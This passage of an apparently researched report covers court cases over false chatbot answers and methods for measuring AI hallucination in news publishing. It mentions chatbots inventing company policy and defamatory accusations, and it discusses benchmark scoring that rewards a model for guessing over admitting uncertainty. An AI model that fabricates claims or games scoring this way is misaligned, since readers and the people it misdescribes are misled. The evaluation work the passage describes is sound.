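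The Act set August 2, 2026 as the starting date for Article 50. Amendments that entered into force on July 27, 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The code of practice on the transparency of AI-generated content isn't binding legislation, but the law firm Grünecker, in *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), considers it a useful guide to the assumptions behind the Act.

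### When a chatbot misleads a customer

The AI Act says little about who compensates people harmed by a false answer, so courts have applied older law. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) describes chatbots filling gaps with invented answers that sound like company policy. The best-known ruling on such an answer is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a British Columbia tribunal decided in 2024.

After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction afterwards. Another page on the site said he couldn't, and the airline refused to pay. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay Moffatt about 800 Canadian dollars. It also saw no reason why a customer should know that one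 part of the site was right and another wrong.

The tribunal reached this result without any information from Air Canada about what kind of software the chatbot was. Moffatt used it in November 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT, so the chatbot may not have run on a large language model. The airline was responsible because it put the chatbot on its site and failed to take reasonable care to ensure that the answers were accurate.

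### When a chatbot defames somebody

American courts have had to consider false statements that chatbots made about people who never used them. ChatGPT told a user that the radio host Mark Walters had embezzled money from a gun-rights organization, and Walters sued OpenAI. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for the company. According to Mondaq's *When ChatGPT Lies*, the court held that a reasonable reader would not take the statement as fact, because OpenAI warns users that answers may be wrong. The court also found that OpenAI had not been negligent, and an expert had testified for the company that it led the industry in trying to reduce such errors.

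The second reason gives developers some incentive to improve their models, because doing so can help them in court. The first gives them an incentive to add warnings, which cost almost nothing and leave the error rate unchanged. A warning also helps the user, who sees it, more than it helps somebody like Walters, whose reputation suffers if the user ignores it.

In a second case, which has gone further, a Delaware judge refused in July 2026 to dismiss activist Robby Starbuck's suit against Google. Starbuck says that Google's Bard chatbot, the predecessor of Gemini, falsely accused him of sexual assault, among other things. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that the judge saw "a new frontier for defamation law" but applied ordinary principles at this early stage. She did not decide whether Google is liable.

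Section 230, a US law, protects websites from liability for what other people post on them. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Large Libel Models Ruling in Germany, Allowing Liability Against Google AI* (2026) argues that this covers Google's ordinary search results but not its AI answers. The law does not protect a company that helps to create the unlawful content. A search engine that links to a false accusation is passing on somebody else's words, but an AI that produces an accusation found in none of its sources has created it.

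### German courts on Google's AI answers

German courts have dealt with the same distinction and reached different results. LG München I (2026), a judgment by Munich's regional court on May 28, gives the fullest account of the facts. Google's AI Overviews linked a publishing house and one of its companies to scams and subscription traps, having mixed them up with other, disreputable firms. The publishers and Google agreed on how people came to see this answer. When somebody typed in the company's name, Google's search box suggested adding a word for "scam".

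On February 2 the publishers' lawyers complained by letter and email. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints at that email address and pointed them to an online form, which they filled in. A search on February 10 still produced much the same text, and on February 24 Google asked for more information. Later Overviews included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the other firm.

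Such delays can matter as much as the original mistake. If 100 people a day had seen the false answer, fixing it after two days would have left 200 people misinformed, and after 22 days, 2,200. The company's complaints procedure would account for the additional 2,000 people, even though the model made only one error.

Google argued that it only displayed information from other websites and would be liable only after it was shown an obvious violation. It also pointed to real customer reviews complaining about unfulfilled subscriptions. The court granted most of what the publishers wanted and threatened Google with fines of up to €250,000 per violation. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* gives the court's main reasons: the Overviews use their own words, they contained claims found in no source, and treating them as search results would leave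 victims without a remedy. Google also argued that users could check the links, but the court replied that being able to disprove a statement does not normally excuse the person who made it. This reasoning is similar to that in *Moffatt* and very different from the Georgia court's view of warnings.

Four days later a Berlin court took the opposite view of the same feature. A perfume company had objected to Overviews that named its brands beside links to cheaper imitations. The court considered the Overviews a new format for search results and found no infringement. Grünecker thinks this ruling is a better fit for how AI search works than the Munich ruling, and cites the EU's code of practice, which does not treat AI companies as authors of every output. That support is weak because the code covers transparency, not compensation. The Munich judges pointed out that the AI Act lets people complain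 to a regulator in addition to using their existing legal remedies. The Act therefore leaves open whether those remedies apply to an AI answer.

The outcomes of the Berlin and Munich cases are easier to reconcile than the reasoning. Search Engine Journal's *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer* explains that the Berlin summary accurately repeated what other sites said, while the Munich one made connections that no source had made. A court could therefore hold Google responsible for claims its AI adds and treat faithful summaries more like search results. The outcome would then depend largely on whether the AI's sources supported its answer.

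But grounding can be hard to judge. On September 24, 2026, a court in Aachen ordered Google to stop spreading an AI answer about a doctor who had recently left his post. The answer described criminal allegations and court proceedings, but the proceedings, though real, concerned another man, also a former university professor. A reviewer who checked only that the proceedings had taken place would have approved the answer. The doctor had sent Google a detailed explanation in late August, and in mid-September the company said it would do nothing. The court issued its order without hearing from Google, which can still challenge it. No higher court has resolved the disagreement, because Google reportedly settled the Munich case after announcing an appeal.

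A more accurate model might not have confused the doctor with the other man, or the publishers with the disreputable firms. But German courts have not demanded perfection. In an order of September 2025, a Hamburg court held Google responsible for an Overview containing invented, harsh customer criticism of a company. According to etailment's *Google-KI-Übersicht* (2026), the court said that Google is not liable for every error but must act once somebody specifically shows that a statement is false. Grünecker reads the Munich ruling as going somewhat further, since it suggests that Google must compare a disputed answer with its sources even when the violation isn't obvious.

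Google both builds the model and publishes the answers, so these cases don't show how a court would divide responsibility between two companies. If a newspaper publishes a false summary made with another company's model, the Munich court's reasoning suggests that the newspaper would be responsible, because readers would take the summary as the newspaper's own statement. Whether the newspaper could then recover its losses from the developer would depend largely on their contract.

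## What evaluations should measure

A newspaper that has to answer for false statements needs to know how many it publishes, while the developer of its AI model needs to know how many the model makes for thousands of customers whose working practices the developer can't observe. No single test measures both, so two people citing different tests can easily disagree about whether a new model improved safety.

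### Four objects of evaluation

An evaluator can test the model, the product, the publishing workflow or the effect on readers. The publishing workflow is everything a publisher does to a draft, from the first version to the last correction.

| Object | Question the test answers | Who can run it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | How often are its claims wrong, for a stated task and set-up? | The developer, or outsiders with access to the model |
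| Product | How often is the answer on the user's screen wrong? | The company that sells it, or outsiders, who see only the current version |
| Publishing workflow | How many wrong claims get past all the publisher's checks? | The publisher, or an auditor it lets in |
| Effect on readers | What do people believe or do after reading? | Anyone who can survey or observe readers |

If a model gives the wrong date for an election, a model test counts the mistake whether or not it is later corrected. A product test doesn't count it if a search result corrects it, and a workflow test doesn't count it if an editor does. A test of readers counts only the people who came to believe the wrong date, and there may be none if every reader has an official polling card at home. The BBC, EBU and Oumi studies were product tests. They show what the assistants and Google displayed, but not how many people the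 errors misled.

### Three layers and a call for a science

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) sorts tests into three layers. The capability layer covers the technology, including its training data, filters and output. The human interaction layer covers what happens to people who use the technology or see its output. The systemic impact layer covers institutions, the economy and the environment.

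Misinformation shows how the layers differ. A capability test can show that a model tends to produce false statements. Whether people believe them depends on who is reading and how clearly the product labels AI content, so the evaluator has to study people. Whether the false statements damage public knowledge depends partly on fact-checkers and other trusted sources, so the evaluator has to study those too. The researchers stress that the layers need not be studied in order; for example, a psychologist can study why people believe false news before anyone has built a model that writes it.

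The framework is based on the same safety engineering as Leveson's method, and it treats capability tests as necessary but insufficient. For news, its second layer is too broad because it groups editors with readers. Both interact with AI text, but an editor's job is to doubt it, while a reader usually has no reason to. Test results for one group are weak evidence about the other, so publishing needs separate tests for each.

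Weidinger and colleagues also suggest that developers should have the main responsibility for testing capability, and that companies that build applications should have the main responsibility for testing human interaction. Governments and other outsiders are often best placed to study systemic impact. The researchers, who worked at Google DeepMind, note that one company often both develops a model and sells the application. Google does this with AI Overviews, so under their scheme it would have to test both capability and human interaction. The scheme gives no separate role to a newspaper that uses another company's product, although nobody else can easily count the errors the newspaper's editors miss.

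A collection of existing safety tests made in October 2023 consisted mostly of capability tests. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) reports that by December 2023 fewer than 6% of evaluations took account of how people interact with AI, and fewer than 10% considered the wider context. These figures are almost three years old. Model tests would outnumber the others in a well-run field too, because they are much cheaper. But it is hard to defend testing human interaction in fewer than 6% of evaluations when so many risks depend on what people do with the output.

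The 2025 paper draws three lessons from other industries. The first is to measure what happens in the real world, including after release. A US database of vaccine side effect reports helped reveal heart inflammation after Covid vaccination, and health authorities then changed their dosage advice for boys aged 12 to 17. The second is to keep improving the measure. Car safety first focused on drivers' mistakes, then on how well a car protects the people inside, and later also on pedestrians and cyclists. The third is to fund institutions to do this work, such as the US agency that tests cars.

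In AI, the second lesson would mean using problems found after release to improve the tests run before release. In the paper's hypothetical example, a company discovers that its AI-written code works but that users misunderstand and misapply it. The company should then test whether new models write code that people can follow. A publisher could similarly use its log of corrections to decide which mistakes to test for.

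Weidinger, Raji and colleagues described government efforts in 2025 as being at an early stage. They mention Inspect, software from the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) for testing models, and the pilot of ARIA, a programme at the US standards agency NIST that combines model tests with attacks by testers and trials with ordinary users. These shared tools make testing easier to repeat, but a study of a newsroom still needs its editors and readers.

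### Scores that reward guessing

Even a test of the model alone can measure the wrong thing if its scoring rewards guessing. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth used a ten-point scale on which "I don't know" might score below a fair answer containing a false claim.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that adding another test for false claims would not fix the incentive to guess, because the older tests that reward guessing would still outweigh it. The paper proposes changing the scoring of the main benchmarks and stating the new rule in each question. Each question would include an instruction to answer only if the model is more than *t* confident. A right answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a wrong answer would lose *t*/(1 − *t*) points.

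If a model has a probability *p* of being right, the expected score from answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. With *t* at 0.5 a wrong answer costs 1 point, with 0.75 it costs 3, and with 0.9 it costs 9.

Suppose a model is tested on 100 questions. It would always answer 60 correctly, but it would have to guess on the rest, with a 70% chance of being right on each of ten questions and a 10% chance on each of the other 30. If it answers only the first 60, it gets them all right. If it also answers the ten with a 70% chance, it gets 67 right and three wrong on average. If it answers everything, it averages 70 right and 30 wrong.

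| Cost of a wrong answer | Answers 60 | Answers 70 | Answers all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 67 | 70 |
| 1 | 60 | 64 | 40 |
| 3 | 60 | 58 | −20 |
| 9 | 60 | 40 | −200 |

The model's knowledge is the same in every column. If wrong answers aren't penalized, it scores highest by making 30 false statements to get 10 more answers right. A model that adjusted to the stated threshold could get the best score in every row. Kalai and colleagues call this "behavioral calibration" and suggest testing for it by comparing accuracy and errors at different thresholds.

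The right penalty depends on the use, just as pub quizzes and drug doses call for different levels of caution. The researchers consider it impractical to set an ideal penalty for every use, so stating the threshold is a reasonable compromise. Each publisher can then use the row that fits its risks. Adding search does not remove the problem, because right-or-wrong scoring still rewards guessing when the search finds no clear answer.

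### What benchmarks have done since

Some newer benchmarks do penalize wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), which cites the work of Kalai and colleagues, introduced a test that deducts points for wrong answers but not for refusals to answer. Artificial Analysis, the company behind the test, subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones. It also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread because it covers only the questions that a model did not get right. The rate is the share of those questions that the model answered wrongly instead of declining or answering in part.

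In late 2025 Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the best overall score on a new AI reliability benchmark and a hallucination rate of 88%, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. That rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions it did not answer correctly. VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index* gives its accuracy as 54%, so it answered wrongly on 88% of the other 46%, or about 40% of the whole test.

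The latest results, in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), show how much the penalty matters. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, but an overall score of only 46, which implies that it answered about 22% of the questions wrong. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest overall score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%, which together imply that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong. Fable gave more right answers, but also more than four times as many wrong ones. Carbon is the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good.

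A low hallucination rate alone is not enough either. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, at 4%, but its overall score is not among the top three. It therefore got at most about 48% of the questions right and must have declined or only partly answered at least half. *KGHaluBench* (2026) found that GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4, both older models, declined to answer about half of its questions.

*Know2Guess* (2026) counts useful and unnecessary refusals separately. One small model, Qwen3-8B, declined every question it should have declined, but also 36% of the questions it should have answered. A newsroom tool that behaved like this would publish few errors, but reporters would probably stop using it.

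The Intelligence Index, a ranking that Artificial Analysis compiles by averaging several benchmarks, now also penalises guessing. According to VentureBeat, version 4 gave accuracy and hallucination on the index's knowledge test 6.25% of the weight each. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* sets the weights in version 5.0 at 10% for accuracy and 5% for avoiding hallucination. Under these newer weights, the model in the earlier example would earn 11.0 index points by answering 60 questions, 11.2 by answering 70 and 7.0 by answering all 100. Wild guessing therefore still lowers the score, though the newer weights favour accuracy more than the old ones did.

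The rest of the index is less demanding. A version of Humanity's Last Exam, one of the tests that Kalai and colleagues criticized, makes up another 10% and still grades answers as right or wrong. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) criticizes the four benchmarks that dominate rankings for giving no reward for declining to answer. The criticism of the scoring is fair, but "dominate" is out of date, because none of the four is among the nine tests Raschka lists for version 5.0 in *AA Intelligence Index* (2026). He also warns that scores from different versions are not comparable, because a change may come from the tests rather than the models.

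### Testing the model and the checks together

The invented newsroom from earlier shows why an honest, well-scored model test can still mislead a publisher. The newsroom lost the benefit of its new model because its reviewers relaxed and caught 60% of errors instead of 80%. An evaluator can detect this only by measuring each model with and without the normal checks. The table gives the results for a month's 20,000 claims.

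| | Wrong claims without checks | Wrong claims with normal checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1,000 | 200 |
| New model | 500 | 200 |

A model test covers the first column and shows that errors have halved, while a workflow test covers the second and shows no change. Both results are correct, so a salesman could truthfully quote the first and a sceptical editor the second.

The full table also shows that the model improved and the checking got worse. Getting reviewers back to 80% would cut the published errors to 100. If the newsroom had only the second column, it might conclude that the new model was no better and cancel the contract.

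To fill in the first column without publishing unchecked drafts, the newsroom can save a copy of each draft before the reviewers open it, and have separate auditors check samples of both the saved drafts and the published versions. *Evaluation Framework for AI Systems in "the Wild"* (Jabbour, Chang and colleagues, 2025) recommends something similar for decision-support tools: a "shadowing" study, in which evaluators see the AI's output but nobody acts on it. It also suggests comparing the results of a whole process with and without the AI.

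To compare the two models, the newsroom should switch a whole desk at a time and leave it on one model for some weeks, so that reviewers' habits can settle. Half of the desks should start with the new model and half with the old, in case one month's news is harder to report than another's. Assigning stories to the models at random would give a misleading result, because reviewers would see a mixture of good and bad drafts and would probably check them all with the same care. If they caught 70% of every kind of error, the old model would leave 300 wrong claims per 20,000 and the new one 150. The newsroom would expect errors to halve, but they would not once it switched completely and the reviewers relaxed.

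Auditors should also record how long reviewers spend. If reviewers catch fewer errors because they finish in half the time, the newsroom has used the better model to save labour rather than to reduce published errors. It may be content with that, but it should know it has made that choice.

### How many claims to check

Suppose auditors pick claims at random from everything a newspaper has published and find no errors. If 1% of its claims were wrong, the chance of drawing 300 correct ones in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So after checking about 300 claims and finding no errors, the auditors can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the newspaper's claims are wrong. To say that fewer than 0.1% are wrong, they would need about 3,000 claims with no errors. In general, the number needed is about three divided by the error rate they want to rule out.

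These are minimums, because a good newspaper can easily fail such a test. If 0.5% of its claims are wrong, it meets the 1% standard, but a sample of 300 has only a 22% chance of containing no errors. If auditors find one error, they need a sample of about 470 to support the same conclusion.

The calculation also assumes that the claims are independent, but claims from one article often share a source, so they tend to be wrong together. If auditors check *m* claims from each article and the errors within an article have a correlation of *r*, they need roughly 1 + (*m* − 1)*r* times as many claims. With ten claims per article and a correlation of 0.1, they need 570 claims instead of 300. If the claims in each article were always all right or all wrong, they would need 3,000. Taking one claim from each of 300 articles avoids most of the problem, but the auditors then have to open 300 articles.

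Comparing two models takes even larger samples, and a finding of "no change" is useful only if the test could have detected a change. In the newsroom, drafts from the old and new models have error rates of 5% and 2.5%. Auditors need about 900 claims from each model to have an 80% chance of confirming that difference at the usual 5% significance level. Because checks make errors rarer in published work, auditors need about 4,700 claims from each model to detect the same halving there, from 1% to 0.5%. At five minutes a claim, comparing drafts takes about 19 working days and comparing published work takes about 98.

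The auditors' own mistakes matter more as the error rate they are measuring falls. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* cites an audit of MMLU, a popular multiple-choice benchmark, that found faults in about 6.5% of the questions. A benchmark with that many faults can't show whether a newspaper gets 0.5% or 1% of its claims wrong. AI auditors save time but may share the writing model's blind spots, so Weidinger and colleagues recommend comparing these auditors' results with human judgments.

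### Planted errors

Measuring the detection rate takes much less work with planted errors than with audits. Telling an 80% detection rate from a 60% one takes about 80 planted errors under each model, compared with 4,700 audited claims. The reviewers already read the drafts, so most of the extra work is preparing the errors and removing any that the reviewers miss. The newsroom can then combine this detection rate with the error rate from the 900 draft claims to estimate how often it publishes errors.

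The earlier trial, in which reviewers caught 14 of 20 planted errors, was so small that the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 48% to 86%. With 64 of 80 caught, the range narrows to about 70% to 87%.

The accuracy of the estimate depends on how closely the planted errors resemble the model's own. If an editor makes up obvious mistakes, reviewers will catch more of them than of the model's. It is better to reuse mistakes the model actually made, including ones that readers or auditors discovered after publication, because the mistakes reviewers found are the easier ones to catch.

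Planting errors to measure reviewers' detection rate can change that rate. If the model makes 1,000 errors a month, planting 80 more makes little difference to reviewers. If it makes only 20, the same 80 make errors five times as common, and reviewers may become more alert. The measured rate then holds only while the planting continues. That is a good reason to make the planting permanent, because more alert reviewers also catch more real errors.

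### What to record about each error

Auditors should mark each claim twice, once for whether it is true and once for whether the cited source supports it. In Oumi's study of Google, accuracy rose while support from the linked pages fell, which a single combined mark would have hidden.

Evaluations should measure severity separately because random samples rarely contain the worst errors. In the earlier example, ten of the old model's 20,000 claims were defamatory. A sample of 900 draft claims has a 64% chance of including none of them. Auditors can instead check every claim that accuses a named person, and plant invented accusations to see how many the reviewers catch.

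The harm also depends on how many people read an error before somebody corrects it. If a wrong figure stays on a newspaper's home page for half an hour while 20,000 people an hour are reading the page, about 10,000 people see the error. A wrong date in an old article that 50 people a day open reaches about 4,500 in three months. An editor who looked only at how long each error lasted would worry more about the second, and one who only counted errors would treat them as equal. Auditors can account for readership by choosing claims in proportion to how often people view them, which gives the share of claims that are wrong in what people read.

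Evaluations should also measure whether people believe the false content that reaches them. A newspaper could show randomly assigned groups of volunteers different versions of an article, such as one with a label and one without, ask them about the facts, and correct any false statements afterwards. Results for text may not apply to other formats. Weidinger and colleagues cite experiments in which people believed synthetic misinformation more readily in a video than in writing.

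### Comparing with people

A published error rate of 1% is hard to judge without knowing how often people make errors. Russell and colleagues found a hallucinated claim in five of 100 human-written newspaper articles. This is a starting point, but a sample of that size is compatible with a true rate between about 2% and 11%. It also covers only one kind of error in one set of newspapers, so a newsroom needs to measure its own staff's error rate.

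The fairest way to compare the AI models with reporters is to add a third row to the table, for drafts written by reporters under the same deadlines. The auditors should not know who or what wrote each draft, because they may look harder for mistakes in AI text. Suppose reporters get 2% of their claims wrong and the reviewers, who trust their colleagues, catch half of those. The newsroom then publishes 200 wrong claims in 20,000, the same as with either AI model, even though the reporters' drafts contain fewer errors than the new model's.

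Auditors can also send published stories to the people named in them and ask them to identify any errors. These people know facts that no document records. But they may report a fair sentence as a mistake because they dislike it, so someone has to check which of the reported errors are real.

Sometimes the alternative to an AI summary is no summary, because the newspaper would never have paid a person to write one. An evaluation should then compare readers who get the summary with readers who see only the article. A summary that is wrong 1% of the time may still leave readers better informed than a headline alone, but only a test of readers can show this.

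### What model tests do best

Workflow tests address the publisher's question more directly, but model tests use the same questions under the same conditions, so anyone can compare the results and repeat the test. No publisher can match these advantages, which Jabbour and colleagues give as reasons why benchmarks came to dominate the field. They also warn that developers may tune models to a benchmark without improving them for ordinary work.

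A developer can also test a model before release, when it can still retrain the model and nobody has been harmed. But the developer cannot visit every newsroom, law firm and school that will use the model. Weidinger and colleagues suggest that developers imagine some likely uses, starting with the riskiest, and test the model on those. For news, a developer could test summaries of stories whose facts are still changing, which the AI assistants had trouble with in the EBU study.

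Benchmarks also have a cost advantage, even though they have become more expensive. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues report that running HELM, a large collection of tests from Stanford, on 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 in fees for commercial models, plus 20,000 hours of computing on specialized chips for the open ones. But every customer of those 30 models could use the results. The 98 days of checking in the example are nearly five months of one person's work for a result that covers a single newsroom.

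There is almost no difference between the tests when nobody checks the output. When a person asks a chatbot a question in private, the answer on the screen is the published version, so a good product test measures the published error rate directly, as long as its questions are like the ones people really ask.

### Objections to workflow tests

A newspaper with six experienced reviewers learns little from the final error count in a workflow test at a website with one. The test is more useful to the newspaper if the website separately reports its draft error rate, its detection rate and the errors added after review. The newspaper can then use the draft error rate for the same model and task, and measure its own detection rate with planted errors.

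The tests are also slow, and a new model may arrive before the auditors finish. Instead of running one large study, a newsroom can check some published claims every week. Checking 100 a week would give it about 5,200 after a year, which is enough to notice a large change from the year before but not to judge each new model. To judge a new model, it can repeat the 19-day comparison of drafts. It would also have to measure the detection rate again, because reviewers are likely to relax when the model changes. In practice, small newsrooms will have to use model tests to measure accuracy and planted errors to measure checking, and accept a rough estimate of the total.

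Selective reporting is harder to deal with. A publisher can test five desks and announce only the best result, or stop counting after a good month. Developers can also choose benchmarks on which their models do well, but outsiders with access to a model can run the others, while nobody outside a newspaper can rerun its workflow test. The publisher should write down in advance which desks it will test, for how long, and what counts as an error, and then let an outside auditor draw the sample. Regulators could require this where the stakes are high, as they require drug makers to report side effects.

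Publishers also need to decide before an evaluation what they will do with the result. The Washington Post's testers failed most of the podcast scripts in all three rounds, so better measurement would not have changed much. The managers could have agreed before the first round that the podcast would stay in testing until, say, 90% of scripts passed.
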